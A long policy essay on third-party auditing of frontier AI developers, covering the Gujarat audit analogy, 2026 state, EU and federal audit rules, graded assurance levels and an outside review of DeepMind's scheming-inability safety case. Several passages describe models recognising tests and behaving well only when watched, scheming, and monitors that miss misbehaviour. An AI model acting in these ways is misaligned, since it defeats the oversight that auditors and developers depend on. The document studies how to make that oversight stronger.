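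The biggest difference is that a smoke reading is easier to check than a judgment about an AI model. A second team can measure smoke again and compare the result with a numerical limit, but if two evaluators disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer in rare circumstances, there may be no measurement that settles the matter. A bonus for accuracy could then do harm, because in practice it would reward an evaluator for agreeing with the back-checker, and the safest strategy would be to report whatever most experts already believed. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on the audit's result. Gujarat's bonus followed that principle because an accurate auditor earned it whether the plant passed or failed, but such a bonus works only if someone can establish what an accurate answer is.

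Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of candidates. In Gujarat, auditors offered to do more audits than the trial needed. Suppose five organisations can test a model for biological risks, but two do other work for the developer and one lacks the required security clearance. Only two are then left in the draw, though the developer still cannot choose between them.

Public appointment also has drawbacks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that it adds bureaucracy, which may delay audits and reduce their number. The appointed auditors may also get less access than a public authority would. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding every expert with ties to the industry would leave too few auditors. They suggest public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and they want auditors to justify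 and disclose any exceptions.

Paying METR from a central pool would do little to make it more independent of developers, because it depends on them for access and not for fees. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's reform would be a right of access that a developer could not withdraw after an unfavourable report.

Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the state pollution board could shut them down. An AI developer that ignored an unfavourable report would have much less to fear.

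### What a second team could check

A second team could verify many parts of an AI review. It could test whether the evaluation environment was cut off from the internet, and confirm which version of the model the evaluator tested, which safeguards were on, and whether the report included every run. It could also look up training records or ask different employees the same factual questions. METR's follow-up question to Anthropic in 2025 shows that such a check can change an answer given in good faith.

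Test scores can also be back-checked, as long as readers allow for chance. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 60% of 200 tasks, and a second team runs the model on 200 equally difficult tasks, the two scores should be within about 10 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A second score of 40% would need an explanation. For tests that require judgment, such as deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, two teams could classify the same transcripts separately and publish how often they disagreed.

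A back-check that uses the same method as the original test can also miss the same errors. Gujarat's back-checkers used the same technology as the auditors, so they could catch invented readings but not faults in the standard method. Similarly, an AI model that detects that it is being tested may behave well in both the original test and the back-check, just as a plant may run its filters when the auditor visits. At least some back-checks should therefore use a different method or examine records of the model's ordinary use.

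How often to check an evaluator's work depends on how many reports it produces. If each visit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents results on ten visits has about an 89% chance of facing at least one. AI evaluators publish far fewer reports, and each may influence an important decision, so it would be better to check part of the evidence in every review than to repeat one review in five.

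Judgments about hidden tendencies are the hardest part to check, but Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal that may help, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A developer or regulator could similarly train a model to have a specific hidden flaw, mix it with ordinary models, and ask evaluators to examine them all. Because the flaw is known in advance, the results would give a rough estimate of how often each evaluator misses such a flaw. The estimate might be too optimistic, since a planted flaw could be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

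## AI laws and agreements that call for outside auditors

Gujarat's audits reduced pollution because the state board could act on them. Governments have only recently begun to decide what should happen after an outside auditor reaches a verdict on an AI developer. In 2026 Illinois adopted the first American law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, California set up a system for recognising AI auditors, and six technology companies signed a White House accord promising outside review. The European Union already had its own rules. The legal effect of an auditor's verdict varies greatly across these laws and agreements, and some give it no legal effect.

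### California's verifiers and auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate some AI auditors as independent verification organisations, meaning it considers them expert at assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending organisations that fall short.

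The enacted text of SB 813, as reproduced in CalMatters' legislative database (*SB 813*, 2026), keeps the auditee-pays model. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

Developers do not have to hire a verifier. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and funding, but the report need not include its findings about any developer. The agency must also post a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. The state will have examined the auditor and not the AI system, so the notice is a better guide to what a designation means than the statement by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, that the law would help ensure that AI "remains safe and beneficial".

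AB 1405 covers auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), this means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen would probably not count unless it was part of a compliance audit, so METR could do much of its current work without registering.

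Under the independence rules, a registered auditor may not audit its own work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Goodfire, which helps OpenAI monitor its training, therefore could not audit the monitoring it helped build. A former employee of the developer who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team.

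Legislators weakened one of these rules before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and ask the developer for a job as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor's report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. This addresses a common problem in AI evaluation, where readers see the conclusion without the caveats. But the law does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company it audited, and it does not require anyone to publish the report.

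If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Anyone can report misconduct, and the law protects the auditor's employees if they do. They are the most likely to complain, since most outsiders will never see an audit report. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their own professional standards.

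### What SB 813 originally offered developers

California legislators replaced the contents of SB 813, an unrelated bill, with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have protected the developer in court, but this protection became weaker as the bill moved through the Legislature. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source.

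| Version | Who would appoint the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit over injury or property damage |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Attorney general | Certification is an affirmative defence |
| Next version | Attorney general | The court presumes that a certified model's developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Presumption removed |
| Enacted law | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

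An affirmative defence lets a defendant win even if the plaintiff proves the rest of the case. Under the first AI version, an injured person could have shown that a developer ignored an obvious danger and still lost, because the model held a certificate at the time of the injury.

The presumption was weaker because a plaintiff could rebut it with evidence. Plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have mattered most to those who had little inside evidence and hoped a jury would infer carelessness from the accident itself. It would have mattered less in a product defect claim, where the developer's care is often irrelevant.

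The enacted law makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show the court that it had an audit, and the victim can argue that the auditor missed what mattered. The clause refers only to an audit having taken place and does not specify how much weight courts should give it or whether its result should count.

Legislators also narrowed the verifiers' job. The early drafts would have required certifying bodies to withdraw a certificate from any model that stopped meeting their requirements, but the enacted law does not provide certificates for models. Legislators also changed the definition of a covered audit from an assessment of whether the AI system itself met the state's minimum safety requirements to one of the developer's internal controls.

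### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later.

The requirement applies to large frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a few companies are likely to qualify.

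*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a duty for developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The law makes audits compulsory but lets the developer choose the auditor, the same arrangement that produced unreliable reports in Gujarat.

The law firm Akerman explains that auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated safety protocols. This is useful because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company runs the tests it has promised. But a developer with weak protocols can still do well in such an audit. Suppose one developer promises to monitor all its internal AI agents and monitors 95% of them, while another promises to monitor 10% and does. The second would get the cleaner report, though it monitors a much smaller share of its agents.

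The Act limits this problem by specifying what the protocols must cover. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists catastrophic-risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must publish these protocols and update them every year, so critics can at least see when a promise is weak. It must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. The Act separately regulates the auditor's access and the reporting, retention and publication of audit results.

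An auditor's adverse finding matters mainly as evidence of a violation. DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers must comply with the protocols they publish, so an auditor who finds a departure from them has probably found a violation of the Act. The Act sets penalties for violations, with a separate level for repeat violations. If the developer had followed its protocols but the auditor thought they were inadequate, the state would have much less to act on.

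### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models separately. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and attach the CE mark.

For most of these uses, Article 43 has providers assess their own systems. A hiring system that no outsider has examined can therefore carry the same mark as a breast implant. Buyers can tell the difference by checking for a notified body's identification number, which follows the mark when such a body took part in the assessment.

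Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. The provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body must examine the provider's quality system and technical documents. The provider normally chooses this body, but a public authority acts as the notified body if the police or immigration services will use the system. AI in a medical device generally goes through the assessment that medical-device law already requires. Authorities can allow a high-risk system to be used before it is assessed for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

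A notified body's decisions have legal force because the body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate, as it can for medical devices. National law determines whether a careless notified body owes damages to victims, as it did in the PIP litigation.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no certificate. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator.

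That expectation comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model alongside their own staff. There are two exceptions:

1. The developer can show that, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable.
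2. The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable because few evaluators can do this work. But whether a developer finds one depends partly on the terms it offers. An evaluator may decline if the developer allows too little time or demands strict confidentiality, and the developer can then report that its search failed.

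Under EU law, the European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and can order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, even after a favourable external evaluation. These powers could provide a second check, but only if the Commission has the staff and the will to use them.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside review, and a board committee to oversee all three.

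The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's clause on outside review, under which companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. A single auditor or evaluator is enough to meet the clause, and the wording could cover either a thorough audit or a few weeks of testing.

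Under the US AI accord, the company decides what kind of audit it gets. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. In the weeks after the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to very different terms with their evaluators.

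Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in each company's technology. He posted this within a day of the signing, before any outside evaluator could have done the work, so people may already be reassured by the promise of an evaluator's verdict.

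### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require "very large" frontier developers to be assessed by licensed independent verification organisations. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

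These verifiers would have a harder job than Illinois's auditors. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, they would assess whether a developer's safety framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. A developer could not pass simply by following a weak framework. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a verifier's warning could lead to action.

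The bill as introduced would also override state laws on auditing. A developer with revenue of $1 billion a year would probably have to undergo an annual audit in Illinois but would be too small for the federal assessments, so the bill could end the developer's only compulsory audit.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. Fathom welcomed the bill as a way to create a competitive market of verifiers. More verifiers would help with the shortage, but if developers choose among them, competition could reward the most lenient ones. Becker and Milbourn's study suggests this happened among credit rating agencies.

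The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

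Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will also take over the House committee responsible for it. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to become chairman.

### One clearance and one disaster

Suppose a developer hires one auditor, which reports that the developer's safeguards are working. Three months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. Investigators find that a monitor meant to catch such misuse had been off since before the audit. The auditor had asked whether the monitor was running and accepted the developer's answer without checking the logs.

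| Instrument | What the developer could face | What the auditor could face | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Lawsuits in which the audit may count as evidence | From 2029, removal from the registry if it broke the audit rules | Whether the auditor owes the victims anything |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Penalties if it broke its published protocols | Probably a claim under general negligence law | How far the clean report would help the developer |
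| EU rules on high-risk systems, if a notified body took part | Fines and an order to correct or withdraw the system | Loss of its status as a notified body, and damages in some countries | How each country's courts would judge the auditor's care |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Fines and restrictions on the model | No specific penalty | How much weight the Commission would give the evaluation |
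| White House accord | Questions from its own board | Only what its contract provides | Whether the public would learn of the failure |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An emergency order suspending the model | Possible loss of its licence | What a later version would contain |

The developer can be held responsible almost everywhere, since none of the laws in force treats an audit as a complete defence. The auditor's responsibility is much less clear. AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe important gaps in its evidence. It might have complied with that rule by writing that it had relied on the developer's word about the monitor, though the agency could still ask whether it had followed professional standards. But only the developer would have received that warning, and it already knew that nobody had checked the logs.

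Neither California law specifically lets victims sue the auditor or protects the auditor from being sued, so victims would have to rely on older case law. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an auditor of company accounts is generally liable for ordinary negligence only to its client. Other people can sue over careless misstatements only if the auditor specifically meant to influence them. However, in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), an appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, because she had trusted the magazine's seal of approval when she bought them.

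The patients in the hypothetical had never heard of the auditor, so they had not relied on its report. A company that bought the model after reading the report might have a better claim for its financial losses than a patient's family would have for a death. *Bily* concerned financial losses, and a court might well treat deaths differently, but the families could spend years waiting for a ruling. Legislators could settle the question by stating what an AI auditor owes to people outside its contract.

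### Whether a pass should protect a developer in court

An honest audit produces a written list of a developer's weaknesses, which a victim's lawyer may later obtain, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against an audit. Legal protection would give the developer a reason to accept that risk, and it could also make developers pay for safeguards that a certifier demands.

If the certifier is strict, legal protection can lead a developer to spend more on safety than the threat of a lawsuit would. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a safeguard would reduce the chance to 1%. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage would spend up to $30 million on the safeguard, because that is what it saves on average. A certificate that gives complete legal protection would save the developer the full $40 million in expected damages, so if the certifier requires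 the safeguard, the developer would spend up to $40 million to get certified.

A lenient certifier has the opposite effect. The developer can get the certificate without the safeguard, and then gains nothing in court by adding it. Even partial protection from liability can discourage the developer from adding the safeguard. If the safeguard costs $20 million, it is worth buying only when the developer expects to pay at least two thirds of the damage. Many developers may already expect to pay less than that, because victims can struggle to prove what caused their losses and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the company.

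Protection also makes a favourable verdict more valuable, so developers have more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Credit ratings became worth more to banks when regulators linked them to capital requirements, and issuers could choose among the agencies. SB 813's first AI version would have created a similar situation. The next version would at least have required the attorney general to set rules on conflicts of interest.

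The most serious objection is that a lawsuit is a second check. The two sides can demand records and question witnesses, and a judge or jury may see evidence that the auditor never asked for. In the hypothetical, a court could discover that the monitor was off. If the certificate had already decided the case, the developer would have had no need to contest that evidence, and the law would have created the reliance on a single evaluator.

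California was right to make audits relevant but not conclusive. But SB 813 gives developers little reason to hire a verifier, and they may ignore it unless customers or insurers ask for verification. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring the audit, so it does not need to offer developers legal protection as an incentive.

A state that wants to reward voluntary audits with legal protection could have courts treat an audit as good evidence of care for the controls the auditor tested, but give the developer no credit for anything the auditor took on trust. The list of limitations that AB 1405 requires would help a court tell the two apart, and auditors must keep the underlying evidence for ten years.

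## A proposal for graded assurance and supervised auditors

A company could keep its promise under the White House accord with a few weeks of testing or a year of close inspection, and the public might hear either one called an independent audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose distinguishing such reviews by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how long the auditor works, what it is allowed to see and how much it accepts on the company's word. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but they are open about what the less thorough audits cannot show.

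The proposal calls for audits that cover a whole company, because an auditor can be right about one part of it and wrong about the overall risk. It calls this mistake an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may find that a company controls its main public model well but never see a riskier internal version. A system may also become less safe after the test because the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A company with a secure public service may also store its model weights carelessly.

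### What an auditor can conclude at each level

**AAL-1 (limited assurance)** is a review of one system that typically lasts a few weeks. The auditor queries several versions of the model through the developer's interface, reads the model's chain of thought and can switch off its safety filters. The auditor sees a few internal documents and may interview key staff, but largely accepts the company's statements about training and internal practice without verifying them. It may conclude that it found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability within those limits, but it could easily miss an undisclosed system or deliberate concealment.

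**AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** takes months and costs roughly $1 million or more. The auditor examines samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and the company's unredacted safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe enough). It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. It can then report, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular launch. It still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

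An **AAL-3 (high assurance)** audit lasts for years and covers everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude it. The auditor has full access to the models' internals, can question all relevant staff, and monitors training and deployment continuously. It also uses compute accounting, a record of where the company's computing power went, to look for large undisclosed training runs, and can report that it found none above an agreed size. The auditor must assume that its monitoring tools work and that at least one member of the auditing group is honest and competent.

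**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** should convince even a rival government that suspects the company of cheating. Auditors would inspect sites without warning, rely on tamper-evident records and destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes. Several independently selected teams would verify the results without sharing tools or suppliers. Irregular's four clients would have failed this condition. The auditors could then verify compliance with an agreed restriction even if the company had tried to evade it. They would still have to assume that nobody had invented a completely new way to cheat or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography.

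In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2.

### One claim at four levels

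A developer might claim, "Our monitors cover all internal use." The following invented conclusions show how far an auditor could support that claim at each level.

| Level | Conclusion the evidence would support |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "The company's documents state that monitors cover all internal use. The monitor was running on the one system we tested." |
| AAL-2 | "All 300 sessions in our random sample had a working monitor. We assume that the company's session log is complete." |
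| AAL-3 | "We track internal use continuously. Monitored sessions and known training runs account for 98% of the company's computing power." |
| AAL-4 | "Tamper-evident records show no unmonitored use above the agreed size, even allowing for attempts to hide it." |

The AAL-2 sample is informative but leaves room for many exceptions. If 1% of sessions had no monitor, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the logged sessions lack a monitor. At a company with a million sessions a month, that could still mean thousands of unmonitored sessions. A sample of any size would also miss a system that never appears in the log.

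Compute accounting addresses the missing-log problem by comparing the computing power the company used with the activities it has disclosed. A similar comparison could have exposed PIP's fraud. The unexplained 2% might be measurement error or hidden use, and the auditor would have to investigate to find out which.

None of these conclusions shows that the monitors work well. A monitor could cover every session and still miss most of the misbehaviour, so a reader who cares about detection needs a separate finding on how much the monitors detect.

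### What the levels do not measure

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by their procedures, and their descriptions of the levels include no estimate of how often an audit at each level would miss a serious flaw. A customer can learn that an AAL-2 audit is more thorough than an AAL-1 audit, but not whether it catches 60% or 90% of serious flaws. Tests with planted flaws could help estimate these rates.

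AAL-1 may also be losing value as models improve, so an auditor who repeats exactly the same procedure in 2027 could learn less than in 2026. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. This problem particularly affects tests for deception that look only at a model's outputs.

Greater access doesn't remove all uncertainty. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a co-author of the AAL proposal, explains that a broader evaluation has more sources of variation in its result. Testing several interacting agents is harder than testing one model. An auditor at AAL-3 would be much less likely to miss an undisclosed system than one at AAL-1, but might still be unable to predict how the known systems will behave together.

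### Making findings expire

A finding that was accurate when the auditor wrote it can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. If one of these conditions changed materially, the finding would lose its full status until the auditor reviewed it.

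Auditors should look more often at things that change quickly. Under the proposal, they would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated monitoring would track the behaviour of live systems.

The difficulty is deciding which changes are material, and the proposal acknowledges that there is no consensus. If a developer has a 10% chance of making a material change in any week, a finding has only about a 28% chance of lasting 12 weeks. A broad definition could make findings lapse so often that readers ignore the warnings, while a narrow one would leave outdated findings in force.

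Under the proposal, companies would tell auditors about planned changes. But a company that wants to keep a favourable finding has a reason to call a change minor, so auditors also need to monitor for changes themselves.

### Choosing, paying and supervising auditors

Developers and evaluators mostly negotiate their contracts privately. Brundage and colleagues think standard terms on access, independence and reporting would make opinion shopping harder. Such terms would stop a developer from favouring the evaluator that accepts the worst conditions, but the developer could still choose one whose methods tend to produce favourable results.

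Changing how auditors are chosen and paid could address that problem. The proposal calls for progress on alternatives to the auditee-pays model by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 it would bar developers from paying at all. The Gujarat trial supports making both changes together, but the laws that California and Illinois adopted that year still let developers choose their auditors.

The authors also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often question a firm's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%. That would be difficult because so few companies build frontier models, and the authors suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. An auditor could also work for other kinds of client, but it might then have less time to develop expertise in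 frontier systems.

Another safeguard is to separate auditing from consulting and other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators made a similar demand in an open letter. But Anthropic plans to pay Accenture, a business partner, directly for its work as an embedded evaluator.

People would need to have a cooling-off period before moving from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. This would limit loyalty to a former employer and the temptation to please a future one. California's AB 1405 requires a wait only for people joining an auditor.

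Few organisations have all the expertise needed for a broad audit, so the paper recommends subcontracting and consortia. The lead auditor might have to sign the conclusions personally, a requirement that improved results in financial auditing. Dividing the work does not by itself provide a second opinion, as with OpenAI's four assessors, but the paper also recommends that auditors document their methods well enough for another auditor to repeat them.

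The proposal also includes an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements. A firm could then qualify to test cybersecurity, for example, without claiming to understand biological risks.

The proposal calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The non-profit would set standards, inspect audits and be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also maintain a public page for each developer showing its lead auditor and latest findings.

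Under the proposal, if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning that it treats the refusal as evidence against the company. Financial auditing already has similar rules. Adverse inference helps offset a developer's control over access, but the auditor has to be willing to risk its relationship with the developer.

### AEF-1 and Apollo's principles

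The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, already covers some of these safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, it bars payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose their methods. SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1 in all its model assessments.

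On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The next day, it published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which proposed that embedded evaluators assess specific claims and report the results publicly. On 1 October, it set out four claims that it thought every safety case about scheming must make. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend.

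AEF-1 mainly governs the relationship between evaluator and developer, while Apollo's principles concern what the evaluator must answer. It would make sense to use both, because an evaluator could meet AEF-1's conditions on payment and conflicts of interest and still produce a vague report, or could write a precise report on a well-defined claim while depending on the developer for most of its income.

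One developer, OpenAI, also supports the claim-based approach. It considers evaluation reports most useful when they specify which claim a test was designed to check. This can keep readers from mistaking a test of what a model can do for evidence of what it will do.

The weakness of assessing specific claims is that someone has to choose them. Apollo's work at OpenAI covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not merely because it is unfavourable. If the most doubtful claim is not among those chosen, the report can be accurate and still omit what a reader most needs to know. Assurance levels would help if evaluators assigned one to each claim, because they may test one claim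 thoroughly and take another mostly on trust in the same report.

Apollo Research has a stricter rule on personal conflicts of interest than Brundage and colleagues propose. Its published norms bar anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding the developer's shares directly, and would let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

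### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can examine a developer's reasoning even without confidential access. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested a public argument that Google DeepMind had made about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Its case had two main premises:

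1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need stealth comparable to that of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary stealth or the necessary awareness.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the second with tests on simplified tasks. But no test of Gemini's abilities can establish the first premise, which is about what a model would need in order to cause harm.

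Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then used Assurance 2.0, a method for finding any credible doubt that could change a safety case's conclusion. In smaller groups, they checked the logic, searched for counterexamples and built opposing arguments. They also made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, to judge whether DeepMind had overlooked any.

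The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the intention behind its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for presenting its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

They objected mainly to the first premise. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change that ordinary checks failed to stop, and this required no unusual stealth.

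The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had defined severe harm as a loss of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Both events were accidents, so they do not show how much stealth a model would need to get a deliberately harmful change past review. But they do undermine DeepMind's supporting claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found that DeepMind offered little more than an analogy to employees as support for this claim.

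The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to do so themselves. It also left unclear whether "the model" included tools, memory and other additions. DeepMind applied its argument to internal use without specifying whether this meant use by its own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. This matters because a model with access to Google Search or Android could cause far more damage than one that a few researchers use.

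The reviewers were also concerned about how long the argument would remain valid. Situational awareness and some of the abilities involved in stealth also make an AI product more useful, so DeepMind was likely to strengthen them in later models. The reviewers wanted the company to specify what behaviour would show that its argument no longer held. Like an audit, a safety case of this kind needs an expiry condition.

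It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The objections would be much more serious if the company had relied on it for a decision.

The review took about four person-months and exposed no secrets, so developers could get a second check on their reasoning that takes little work by publishing their safety cases. But the reviewers could not confirm what had happened inside DeepMind, so their work provided less evidence about its practices than an AAL-1 audit would. Closer contact would also have saved effort, because DeepMind could probably have answered some questions, such as who was using the model, in a short meeting.

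### The security cost of more reviewers

Checking facts inside a developer requires access, and every additional organisation with access creates another way for secrets to escape. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven kinds of security risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
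- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- theft or misuse of login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The list came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising these risks, but the theft of METR's access key shows that at least one of the risks is real.

If five organisations had deep access and each independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9.6%. A leak from a team that reads selected records on the developer's premises would be much less dangerous than one from a team that holds a copy of the model. The risk is greatest at AAL-4, where several teams would have full access to the company.

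Brundage and colleagues respond with security measures from other industries. In company mergers, for example, "clean teams" read confidential documents but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could let only a few people see the most sensitive evidence. Secure computing environments could let an auditor run tests without taking the model away or showing the developer the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

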